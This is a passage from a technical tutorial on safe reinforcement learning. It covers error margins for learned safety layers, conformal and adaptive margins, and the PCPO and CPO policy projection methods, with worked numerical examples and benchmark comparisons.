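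The room now stays within its limit of 0.90. However, 0.01 does not bound the error for every permitted action, because the error is $0.02a_1 + 0.01a_2$, which reaches 0.03 when both commands are at their maximum of 1. At a temperature of 0.80 and a proposed action of $(1, 1)$, the layer with a margin of 0.01 returns $(0.52, 0.76)$, and the true temperature is 0.908, above the limit. With a margin of 0.03, it returns $(0.36, 0.68)$, and the temperature is 0.884.

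A constant margin of 0.03 is wasteful for small actions. If the engineer knows each sensitivity to within $e_i$, the margin can grow with the action:

$$c(s) + g(s)^\top a + \sum_i e_i \lvert a_i \rvert \le c_{\max}$$

The set of actions that satisfy this condition is still convex. With $e = (0.02, 0.01)$, the layer changes the original proposal $(0.8, 0.4)$ to about $(0.333, 0.167)$, which brings the true temperature to exactly 0.90.

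Margins for separate errors add up. If the temperature sensor is accurate to within 0.005, the layer needs an extra margin of 0.005. Random disturbances with a known bound can be handled the same way, but normally distributed noise has no bound, so any finite margin will occasionally be too small. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.005 and the margin for it is 0.015, an action whose expected outcome lies on the tightened limit has a 0.135% chance of breaking the true limit. Over an episode with 1,000 such independent steps, the chance of at least one violation is 74%.

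The inequality above also covers only the next step. If staying within a limit requires room to brake, the engineer has to include the error bound when computing a robust control-invariant set. If the margin is too large, there may be no action that meets the tightened limit, and the layer then has to use its fallback.

### Why a low validation error is not enough

Engineers usually judge a fitted model by its average error on held-out records, but this average can be small even when the maximum error is large. A model with no error on 99% of records and an error of 0.1 on the rest has an average error of 0.001, yet it needs a margin of 0.1.

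The held-out data also contains different actions from those the layer will execute. The layer intervenes least where the model underestimates the danger, and a policy trained for reward often operates close to the limit. Both effects make the layer more likely to execute actions for which an underestimate causes a violation.

Less varied data can even lower the validation error while making the layer worse, as it did for Dalal and colleagues. In the server room, for example, suppose the operators always slowed the second fan half as much as the first, so that $a_2 = a_1/2$ in every record. The true sensitivities are now $(0.10, 0.05)$, but a network that outputs $(0.05, 0.15)$ fits the records equally well, because both give a rise of $0.125a_1$. Its validation error is zero, but the projection depends on each fan's separate effect, which can't be determined from these records. For the proposal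 $(0.8, 0.4)$, the layer returns $(0.7, 0.1)$ and predicts 0.90, but the true temperature is 0.925.

### What each error estimate guarantees

The engineer can obtain a margin in several ways, and the choice determines what the layer can promise.

| Source of the margin | Main condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Known bound | The bound holds in every state and for every action | Every step is safe |
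| Gaussian process | The true function is as smooth as assumed | All steps are safe with high probability |
| Conformal prediction | New cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases | The margin covers a new case with a chosen probability |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The error can be measured after each step | The margin is large enough on a chosen share of steps in the long run |
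| Disagreement within an ensemble | None stated | No formal guarantee |

Known bounds come from physics, data sheets or tolerances, like the 20% in the example. They give the strongest guarantee, but a bound that covers the worst case everywhere often makes the layer rule out many safe actions.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that returns a mean prediction $\mu(s,a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s,a)$, which grows with distance from the data. The layer enforces

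$$\mu(s, a) + \beta\,\sigma(s, a) \le c_{\max},$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives more confidence. The margin is thus small where there are many records and large where there are few. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, note that these methods usually require heavy computation and an initial policy that already stabilizes the system.

Because new data shrinks $\sigma$, a machine can start cautiously and act more freely as it learns. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that keeps a set of all the dynamics that remain possible and executes only policies from a pessimistic safe set. It collects measurements where the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which narrows the set of possible dynamics and lets the safe set expand. Under the paper's assumptions, the true system stays safe at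 all times, and exploration ends within a bounded time.

Conformal prediction sets the margin from the model's errors on calibration records, without assuming a smooth function or a particular kind of noise. The engineer runs the finished model on these records, calculates each underestimate and sorts them. With 99 records and a target error rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest value. The next underestimate is then within the margin with probability at least 95%, if the new record and the calibration records are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

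Successive steps of an episode are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. The engineer can instead set the margin using the model's largest underestimate from each independent episode, so that it covers a whole new episode with the chosen probability. But the new margin changes the layer's corrections, and therefore the states that the machine visits.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) addresses this by first using conformal prediction to adjust the point at which a learned safe controller takes over. It then verifies the system with this adjustment in place, so that the probabilistic guarantee applies to the states the system actually reaches. Such checks need many episodes. Even if 1,000 independent test episodes contain no violation, the true violation rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence.

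### Adjusting the margin during operation

Adaptive conformal inference updates the margin after every step, so it does not need exchangeable data. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies it to a filter that replaces an unsafe policy with a learned safe one. The filter switches between the two instead of projecting actions.

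A learned value function estimates how far the vehicle can stay from obstacles after a given action. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It observes the next state, calculates an updated safety estimate and records by how much the earlier estimate was too optimistic.
2. It sets $\text{err}_t = 1$ if this amount exceeded the current margin, and $\text{err}_t = 0$ otherwise.
3. It updates the working error rate, $\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$, where $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\eta$ the step size.
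4. It takes the $(1 - \alpha_{t+1})$ quantile of all recorded amounts as the new margin.
5. If the task policy's next action does not clear the safety threshold by this margin, the safe policy takes over for that step.

In their simulated car experiment, Huriot and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.05$. Each error then lowers the working rate by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01, so the two balance at one error in five steps. Over $T$ steps, the share of errors differs from $\alpha$ by at most

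$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1 - \alpha_1) + \eta}{T\eta}.$$

If the working rate starts at $\alpha_1 = 0.2$, the bound is $17/T$, or 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps. It holds however the dynamics change, but the errors can still cluster. An error rate of one in five steps also falls far short of enforcing a hard limit.

The car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles, and the filter's only input was overhead images. During training, the speed was constant and the steering exact. In three of the four test conditions, random disturbances changed one or both by up to 100%. The table shows the average number of unsafe steps over 16 runs of about 600 steps each.

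| Test condition | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Both random | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

All cars reached the goal five times. Under the training conditions, the adaptive filter used the safe policy on 22.3 steps per run, compared with 10.2 for the fixed threshold.

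On CarGoal, a harder navigation task from Safety Gymnasium, the car took 140.1 unsafe steps per 1,000 with the fixed threshold and 19.9 with the adaptive filter at $\alpha = 0.1$. Both filters greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.92 without a filter to 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 0.80 with the adaptive one.

In these results, a step is "unsafe" if the learned value function fell below its threshold, whether or not the car hit anything. The guarantee also applies only to the learned value of the next state. If the value function misclassifies dangerous states as safe, the filter can meet its target rate even though the car collides.

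A projection layer for a measurable quantity, such as temperature, would avoid this problem. After each step, the layer can compare its prediction with the thermometer reading to calculate the true prediction error, then use the same update for $\varepsilon$. Huriot and colleagues did not test this combination.

### A safety critic on unfamiliar ground

Ju and colleagues use a projection layer to keep a simulated four-legged robot from falling. Their constraint model is a safety critic, a network that predicts whether the robot will stay upright for a fixed number of future steps. They train five of these networks and base the safety estimate on the most pessimistic ones. The spread $\sigma$ of the five predictions measures their uncertainty.

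With one linear limit, the projection has almost the same formula as the layer of Dalal and colleagues. In the notation used for the server room, the multiplier is

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)^\top \hat a - c_{\max}}{g(s)^\top g(s) + \sigma^2/K}\right).$$

The extra term comes from a slack variable with penalty $K$. A larger $\sigma$ makes the correction smaller, so the layer enforces its limit less strictly when the networks disagree. A safety margin would make enforcement stricter, so the caution has to come from the pessimistic estimate.

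The slack usually changes the correction only slightly, because Ju and colleagues set $K = 1{,}000$. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the correction shrinks by 0.7% when $g^\top g = 0.0125$ and by 47% when $g^\top g = 0.0001$. The slack mainly limits the very large corrections that the original formula produces when the action has little predicted effect.

They trained the critic on flat ground and tested it under stronger pushes on both flat and uneven ground. They compared it with a predictor modelled on SafeFall, an earlier system that detects imminent falls.

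| Measure | Terrain | Safety critic | SafeFall predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes predicted as safe | Flat | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Unsafe episodes predicted as safe | Uneven | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Warning before a fall | Flat | 30.0 steps | 12.1 steps |
| Warning before a fall | Uneven | 24.8 steps | 16.8 steps |

The share of missed dangers more than doubled on the unfamiliar terrain. The spread between the five networks also grew there. An engineer can treat that as a warning sign but can't use it to set $\varepsilon$, because all five networks can make the same mistake. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because Ju and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 60% for the critic, much lower than its error rates imply.

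They also tested a critic that used the simulator's standard equations to predict the next state. In one run on uneven terrain, this critic predicted that safety would drop sharply to about 0.5, when the robot's actual next state scored close to 1, and the layer made needless corrections. A critic that took the action as a direct input coped better with pushes, but the equation-based critic did better when frequent random noise disturbed the actions.

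The robot completed more episodes with the layer than with an unprotected policy or a layer based on a learned barrier function. Looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best overall. With a one-step horizon, the layer failed to detect developing falls, and with 50 steps it was too cautious.

### When the projection is learned as well

A quadratic program returns the nearest action that satisfies the learned model. Some safety layers replace this calculation with a network, which is faster but adds another source of error. The filter of Zhang and colleagues includes a margin $\delta$ in its learned test for safe actions, but a second network outputs the correction, so the executed action may still fail the test if that network is inaccurate. Rerunning the test on the corrected action would detect a poor correction, but not an error in the test itself.

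Chzhen and Donti (2026), in *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections*, learn a projection for safe action sets that are not convex. An encoder network maps each action, together with the state, to a point in an abstract space. It is trained to place safe actions inside a ball and unsafe ones outside it. The method uses one simple formula to move any outside point to the ball. A decoder network then turns the result back into an action, but this action is not guaranteed to be safe.

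The first tests of the method used problems without a robot. When the allowed set was two separate crescents, 84% to 97% of the outputs were inside it, depending on the objective. With two decoders, all outputs were inside. Each output took less than a millisecond to compute.

For two navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the networks were trained on 100,000 state-action pairs from a random policy, about half of them safe. A policy was then trained with PPO and the learned projection. The table gives averages over 50 random seeds, and the cost is the number of violations per 1,000-step episode.

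| Method | PointGoal2: cost | PointGoal2: reward | PointPush2: cost | PointPush2: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 167.5 | 13.3 | 59.9 | 0.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 54.1 | 2.2 | 31.3 | 0.6 |
| PPO with learned projection | 24.3 | −1.1 | 7.7 | −0.1 |

The learned projection reduced violations by more than 85% compared with plain PPO, but the robot earned almost no reward and still broke the limit 24 times per episode on PointGoal2. Inaccurate networks are one possible cause. Another is that Chzhen and Donti count an action as safe if it causes no immediate violation, so an action can count as safe even when the robot is moving too fast to stop. They recommend the method where speed matters more than strict feasibility, and warn that it needs representative examples of both safe and unsafe actions.

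### Why hard safety requires prior knowledge

Each of these margins relies on data or assumptions available before the agent acts. An agent that starts with neither cannot guarantee safety during training. Suppose it has two actions, left and right. In environment A only left is safe, and in environment B only right is safe. The agent cannot tell A from B before its first action, so it chooses left with the same probability $p$ in both. It breaks the limit with probability $1 - p$ in A and $p$ in B, and at least one of these is 50% or more.

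Ray and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous time. The state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, $g$ is known and $f$ is unknown. At the boundary of the safe set, a controller that sees only the current state cannot guarantee safety, because for every action there is some $f$ that takes the system out of the set. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) likewise states that its statistical evidence for learned barrier functions cannot become a proof while the dynamics are a complete black box.

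The argument rules out a guarantee of zero violations, but the number of violations can still be bounded. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min et al., 2021) studies an agent that chooses among a finite number of actions and permanently discards each one the first time it causes damage. The agent discards an action that causes damage with probability $\mu$ after $1/\mu$ tries on average. With three unsafe actions whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the agent tries unsafe actions at most $2 + 10 + 100 = 112$ times on average and suffers damage at most three times. This is acceptable for a machine that can survive three failures, but not if one failure can kill someone.

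Ray and colleagues show that a controller can avoid the impossibility result and guarantee safety if it has a rough model of how actions affect the state and a record of the immediate past. Suppose the liquid in a tank has reached its maximum level and is rising at 1 unit per second. The inflow is unknown, but lowering the pump setting by 1 reduces the rate of rise by between 0.5 and 2 units per second. Lowering it by 3 therefore reduces the rate by at least 1.5, so the level falls by at least 0.5 units per second. The controller does not need to estimate the inflow, because the current rate already includes its effect.

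The theorem requires actions that directly affect every state variable. It therefore excludes the cart on its track, where acceleration changes the position only through the velocity. The theorem also requires actuators strong enough to make the correction.

An agent can also use knowledge about which actions are similar. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) describes an agent that learns the dynamics of actions it has established to be safe and applies what it learns to similar actions in other states. Its safety during training depends on whether the assumed similarities are real.

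Existing records are often the most practical source of training data. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) start with a set of records and a definition of failure. They train an ensemble of dynamics models, then train a filter entirely inside this learned model. The filter projects actions to avoid both failures and regions where the ensemble is uncertain. The filtered policy collects new data, which shrinks the uncertain region, and they retrain the filter to allow more actions.

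In ten training runs on a task where a cart must balance a pole and reach a distant goal, the agent failed at most once per run. On this task and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods Eisele and colleagues compared it with. These counts exclude any failures during initial data collection. On the walker, performance soon stopped improving, which they link to the difficulty of expanding the known region when there are many state variables. They also state that safety carries over to the real system only where the learned model is accurate.

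## Projecting policy parameters onto an expected-cost limit

An algorithm that limits only the average cost can work without a constraint model. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCPO, which estimates this average from recent episodes and moves the policy parameters back to the limit at every training update. PCPO builds on CPO, from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017).

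### Predicting the cost of a new policy

Measuring the expected cost $J_c$ of a new policy requires running it, which may be unsafe. CPO and PCPO therefore predict $J_c$ from episodes of the current policy $\pi_k$.

The prediction uses the cost advantage $A_c(s, a)$. This is the extra future cost to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ instead of letting $\pi_k$ choose. The predicted cost of a new policy $\pi$ is

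$$\hat J_c(\pi) = J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi}\big[A_c(s, a)\big].$$

The average covers the states that $\pi_k$ visits, with less weight on later ones, and the actions that $\pi$ would take in them. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, turns this per-step average into a discounted total.

In reality, the new policy visits different states. For example, if an update makes the warehouse robot faster, the robot passes through distances from the shelf that are not in the data. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that predictions of this kind have the correct value and slope at the current policy. They are therefore accurate for small changes and less accurate for large ones.

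The trust region keeps the changes small by limiting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action distributions differ. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. If the average divergence over visited states is capped at $\delta = 0.01$, the mean action in a typical state can shift by about $0.14\sigma$ per update.

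### The steps of a PCPO update

1. Run episodes with the current parameters $\theta_k$ and calculate $b = J_c(\pi_k) - d$. A negative $b$ means that the policy is within its budget. Yang and colleagues used 50,000 or 100,000 time steps per update on their robot tasks.
2. Estimate the reward gradient $g_r$ and the cost gradient $g_c$, which give the change in predicted reward and cost per unit change in each parameter. The cost gradient is the average of $A_c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$.
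3. Take the step that raises the predicted reward most within the trust region, ignoring cost. Near $\theta_k$, the average KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 (\theta - \theta_k)^\top H (\theta - \theta_k)$, where $H$ is the Fisher information matrix. Its entries describe how strongly each parameter, alone and together with others, affects the policy's action probabilities.
4. Project the result onto the parameters that satisfy the linearized limit $b + g_c^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \le 0$.

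Both steps have exact solutions, which combine into one formula:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta H^{-1} g_r - \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\eta\, g_c^\top H^{-1} g_r + b}{g_c^\top L^{-1} g_c}\right) L^{-1} g_c, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g_r^\top H^{-1} g_r}}$$

The matrix $L$ determines which distance the projection minimizes. The identity matrix gives the Euclidean distance between parameters, and $L = H$ gives the approximate KL divergence between policies.

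Under the Euclidean distance, the projection has the same form as the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, with the predicted excess cost in the numerator.

The matrix $H$ is too large to invert for most networks. For a network with 9,986 parameters, $H$ has almost 100 million entries. PCPO therefore uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates $H^{-1}g$ by multiplying $H$ by a small number of vectors.

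An implementation must also scale the cost gradient correctly. The scale of $g_c$ matters because the formula compares the predicted change in cost with $b$, whereas $\eta$ cancels any constant multiplying $g_r$ in the reward step. Yang and colleagues leave $1/(1-\gamma)$ out of the cost constraint in their main text but include it in their proofs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, copying the constraint without this factor makes every predicted change in cost 100 times too small.

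### An update with two parameters

Suppose a policy has two parameters, both currently 0, and $H$ is the identity matrix. The reward gradient is $g_r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the cost gradient is $g_c = (0, 1)$, and $\delta = 0.02$. The average cost is 0.10 below the budget, so $b = -0.10$. PCPO computes:

- step length: $\eta = \sqrt{2 \cdot 0.02 / 1} = 0.2$, since $g_r^\top g_r = 1$
- reward step: $0.2 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, 0.16)$
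- predicted excess: $0.16 - 0.10 = 0.06$
- projection: $(0.12, 0.16) - 0.06 \cdot (0, 1) = (0.12, 0.10)$

The new parameters use up exactly the remaining budget. The projection leaves the first parameter alone because it has no predicted effect on cost.

CPO handles the two conditions together. It looks for the largest predicted reward among all parameters that satisfy both the trust region and the linearized limit:

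$$\max_\theta\; g_r^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad b + g_c^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \le 0, \quad \tfrac12(\theta - \theta_k)^\top H(\theta - \theta_k) \le \delta$$

In the example, the second parameter can be at most 0.10, and the trust region keeps the parameters within 0.2 of the origin. CPO's update ends at $(0.173, 0.10)$. Its predicted cost is the same as PCPO's, but its predicted gain in reward is 0.184, compared with 0.152 for PCPO. PCPO's update ends 0.156 from the origin, short of the 0.2 that the trust region allows.

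CPO then recalculates its predictions from the sampled episodes and shortens the step until the predictions satisfy the constraints. This line search catches some errors in the linear approximation. PCPO as originally published has no such check.

### Recovering from a policy that is over budget

Random initial parameters or errors in an earlier update can put the current policy over its budget, which makes $b$ positive. The table gives both methods' updates in the example for different values of $b$.

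| Excess before the update | PCPO | CPO | Predicted excess after PCPO | Predicted excess after CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | (0.12, 0.10) | (0.173, 0.10) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | (0.12, −0.10) | (0.173, −0.10) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | (0.12, −0.30) | (0, −0.20) | 0 | 0.10 |

With an excess of 0.10, CPO can still satisfy both conditions. With an excess of 0.30, the trust region contains no parameters that meet the linearized limit. CPO then ignores the reward and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers cost fastest:

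$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g_c^\top H^{-1} g_c}}\; H^{-1} g_c$$

PCPO needs no separate recovery rule because it takes its usual reward step and then projects the policy parameters onto the linearized limit. Yang and colleagues argue that CPO's recovery can slow learning, while PCPO keeps taking reward steps as it brings the cost back within the limit.

The drawback is a longer step. In the last row, PCPO moves 0.32 from the origin, well outside the trust region, where its linear prediction of the cost is less reliable, so the real cost may still exceed the budget after the update.

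### Euclidean distance or KL divergence

The choice of distance matters once $H$ differs from the identity matrix. Suppose the policy's actions are more sensitive to the second parameter than to the first, with

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g_c = (1, 1),$$

and the projection has to remove an excess of 0.05. The Euclidean projection lowers both parameters by 0.025. The KL projection lowers the first by 0.04 and the second by 0.01. Both remove the same predicted cost, but the KL projection changes the policy's actions less.

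The two versions can also stop at different points. Yang and colleagues prove that the KL version stops on the limit only where the reward gradient $g_r$ points in the same direction as the cost gradient $g_c$. At such a point, no small change raises the reward without raising the cost. The Euclidean version instead stops where $H^{-1}g_r$ points in the direction of $g_c$.

With the matrix above and $b = 0$, the Euclidean version stops when $g_r = (1, 4)$, because $H^{-1}g_r = (1, 1)$ and the projection exactly reverses the reward step. The KL version instead lowers the first parameter and raises the second by the same amount, which increases the predicted reward without changing the predicted cost.

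The KL projection is therefore better in theory, but it depends on a good estimate of $H^{-1}g_c$. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the Euclidean version satisfied the constraint better on tasks with many state variables, while the KL version improved reward more steadily. On a traffic task, the KL version violated the constraint more than an algorithm that ignored it. They traced this to the conjugate gradient method, which had not converged after 10 iterations because $H$ was ill-conditioned (its largest eigenvalue was far greater than its smallest). Using 20 iterations reduced both the error and the violations.

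A later method, from *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025), also measures distance between parameters, but estimates the local safe region from the safety scores of sampled episodes instead of a cost function.

### How far one update can exceed the budget

PCPO and CPO have the same worst-case bound for an update that starts from a policy within its budget. For PCPO, the bound applies to the KL version:

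$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon_c$ is the largest expected cost advantage. In each state, average $A_c(s, a)$ over the actions of the new policy, then take the largest absolute value over all states. The derivation has four steps:

1. The projection ensures that the predicted cost $\hat J_c(\pi_{k+1})$ is at most $d$.
2. The true cost can exceed the prediction because the new policy visits different states. Achiam and colleagues prove that the difference is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon_c/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities.
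3. Pinsker's inequality, combined with Jensen's, limits this average distance to $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the average KL divergence.
4. Projecting with the KL divergence does not take the policy out of the trust region if it started within its budget, so $D \le \delta$. Substituting $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ for the distance gives the bound.

Take $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_c = 0.1$. The permitted excess is

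$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \cdot 0.99 \cdot 0.1}{0.01^2} \approx 140.$$

If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total is at most $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. With these settings, the bound is higher than the cost any policy could incur, even one that breaks the limit on every step.

The formula still shows how the settings affect the risk. With $\varepsilon_c$ fixed, reducing $\delta$ to 0.0001, the value that Yang and colleagues used, lowers the permitted excess to 14. The excess approaches zero as the steps do. A discount factor closer to 1 raises the permitted excess, to about 1,400 at $\gamma = 0.999$ with the same $\delta$.

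Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably stays within the budget. It adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost and requires the sum to be at most $d$. With the values above and a policy whose expected cost is 5 below the budget, a change with no predicted effect on cost could have a KL divergence of at most 0.000013, nearly 800 times smaller than $\delta = 0.01$. They chose the trust region instead because the guaranteed steps would be too small in practice.

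For a policy that starts above its cost limit, Yang and colleagues replace $\delta$ in the bound with $\delta + b^2/(2g_c^\top H^{-1} g_c)$. In the last row of the table, this replacement raises the value from 0.02 to 0.065 and makes the permitted excess 1.8 times as large.

These bounds assume that the algorithm knows the predicted cost and enforces the limit on it exactly. In practice, the algorithm estimates the cost from a limited number of episodes and uses a linear approximation of it, which adds errors that the bounds do not cover. CPO therefore adds a safety margin to the cost, which is a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. In CPO's tests, this margin almost completely offset the approximation errors.

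### Why the bound does not limit a single step

Even a permitted excess of zero would not guarantee that every step is safe, because the bound applies to an average. The warehouse robot, for example, met its budget while speeding in half of its episodes. *CAPSULE* (2026) likewise criticizes CPO and PCPO for providing safety only in expectation. To enforce a limit at every step, an engineer has to define the set of acceptable parameters differently, such as with a maximum-cost constraint or a certified region.

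Discounting weakens the connection further. Suppose a robot breaks its limit on every fourth step of a 1,000-step episode. That is 250 violations, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ the discounted cost is only about 25, because violations after the first few hundred steps hardly count.

Many tasks instead set their budget for the total undiscounted cost, so the cost advantage measures a different quantity from the one the budget limits. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, found that this mismatch can cause severe prediction errors and updates that violate the constraint. They propose an estimate for undiscounted costs in finite-length episodes.

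### The original tests

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots with up to 102 state variables. They compared it with a method that raises a penalty on cost when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit throughout training. The penalty method usually reached the limit eventually but overshot it during training. On one task, the cost under the penalty method rose sharply when a four-legged robot learned to run, because the penalty grew too slowly.

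The weight of a fixed penalty was hard to set. The four-legged robot incurred very large costs with a weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with CPO on two of these tasks and two traffic tasks:

| Task | Source of reward | Limited quantity | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collecting green apples | Red fruit collected | 0.1 or 0.2 |
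| Circle | Running in a wide circle | Time outside a narrower region | 5 or 10 |
| Grid | Traffic flow through a road network | Lights that stay red for more than 7 seconds | 0 |
| Bottleneck | Traffic flow through a merge | Human drivers held at low speed for more than 10 seconds | 0 |

The lower budgets for Gather and Circle apply to a simple point robot and the higher ones to a four-legged robot. Each method had five training runs per task.

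Yang and colleagues report that, across the tasks, PCPO had 3.5 times less constraint violation and earned about 15% more reward than the best existing methods. At equal reward, PCPO accumulated 66 times less violation than CPO on Circle with the point robot and 15 times less on Gather. It still did better when they cut the data per update to 1%, although both reward and cost fluctuated more. On the traffic tasks, PCPO slightly exceeded its budget of zero, which they attribute to complex behaviour and a non-convex constraint set.

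In this comparison, CPO ran without its learned safety margin. The very small trust region also suited a method that relies on a linear prediction and does not check the result.

### PCPO and CPO in 2026

More recent results are less favourable to PCPO. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared 12 algorithms on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Each had five training runs of 10 million steps. The table gives return and cost for four of the tasks, averaged over the middle half of the results from the last 100 training epochs.

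| Task | CSPO: return / cost | CPO: return / cost | PCPO: return / cost | PPO-Lagrangian: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 1,729 / 18.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 4,706 / 14.7 | 6,415 / 25.5 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,113 / 22.5 | 607 / 22.6 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.8 / 27.1 | 21.8 / 22.0 |

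PCPO stayed within the cost limit on the three locomotion tasks, but its reward was 24% to 43% lower than CPO's. On PointGoal, it exceeded the limit and also had a lower reward than CPO. CPO was competitive on Ant and Humanoid but exceeded the limit on Hopper, PointGoal, CarGoal (a cost of 27.4) and CarButton (33.3).

Belouadah and colleagues did not investigate why PCPO received so little reward. One possible cause is their trust-region size $\delta$ of 0.01, which was 100 times the value in PCPO's original tests. PCPO may also have given up reward that CPO could obtain at the same predicted cost, as it did in the two-parameter example.

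CPO's results also vary between studies. It scored about 23 on PointGoal here, but only 2.9 on PointGoal1 in Tetteh and Fleming's tests with the same budget. An engineer should therefore rerun these baselines on the intended task before ruling one out. CPO is still a standard baseline, for example in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026).

The new algorithm in the comparison, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), adapts the idea of parameter projection. Like PPO-Lagrangian, it has a penalty weight that rises while the policy is over budget. Because this weight reacts slowly, CSPO adds a correction based on the shortest parameter change that reaches the linearized limit:

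$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{b}{\lVert g_c \rVert^2}\, g_c$$

This is PCPO's Euclidean projection for a policy that is over budget, without the reward step. CSPO applies this projection only partially, by adding a term to the training loss that moves the parameters in the same direction, with a strength of 0.3 on navigation tasks and 0.85 on locomotion tasks. The term is zero when the policy is within its budget. CSPO also avoids the matrix $H$, so each update needs much less computation than in CPO or PCPO.

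CSPO met the budget on all nine tasks, and on the four navigation tasks it had the highest return of any method that did so. On HalfCheetah, however, the FOCOPS algorithm had a return of 2,871 within the budget, compared with 2,008 for CSPO.

A method can avoid $H$ and still exceed the cost budget. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) had already replaced PCPO's two steps with versions that need only ordinary gradients. In the 2026 comparison, its method, CUP, exceeded the budget on Ant (26.6) and PointButton (30.1).

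CSPO still exceeded the cost limit at times during training. On PointGoal, it took 3.1 epochs on average to get back within the limit, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. Each epoch contains 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, so CSPO ran about 60 episodes with policies that exceeded the limit before it recovered.

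## Making parameter projection hold in every state

To keep a limit at every step, a policy has to choose a safe action in every state it can reach, and a single $\theta$ determines all of those actions. The set of acceptable parameters is therefore

$$\Theta = \{\theta : \pi_\theta(s) \in A(s) \text{ for every reachable state } s\}.$$

Each state adds one condition on $\theta$. For the warehouse robot, the conditions are $\theta s \le 2$ for every distance $s$ up to 6 m, and the condition at 6 m implies all the others. With a neural network policy, an engineer can rarely identify one worst state in advance, and a continuous state space gives infinitely many conditions.

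The set $\Theta$ can also be non-convex. Suppose the robot's policy has two weights in series, as in a two-layer network, so that $\pi_\theta(s) = \theta_1\theta_2 s$. With the weights $(2, 0)$ or $(0, 2)$, the robot stands still. Halfway between them, the weights $(1, 1)$ are unsafe, because the robot sets off from 6 m at 6 m/s. When $\Theta$ is not convex, an unsafe $\theta$ may have several nearest points in it, and a solver may find none of them.

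Practical methods replace $\Theta$ with something easier to compute. They limit the worst cost of an episode, certify a small region inside $\Theta$, or test each update before accepting it.

### Turning the worst cost into a sum

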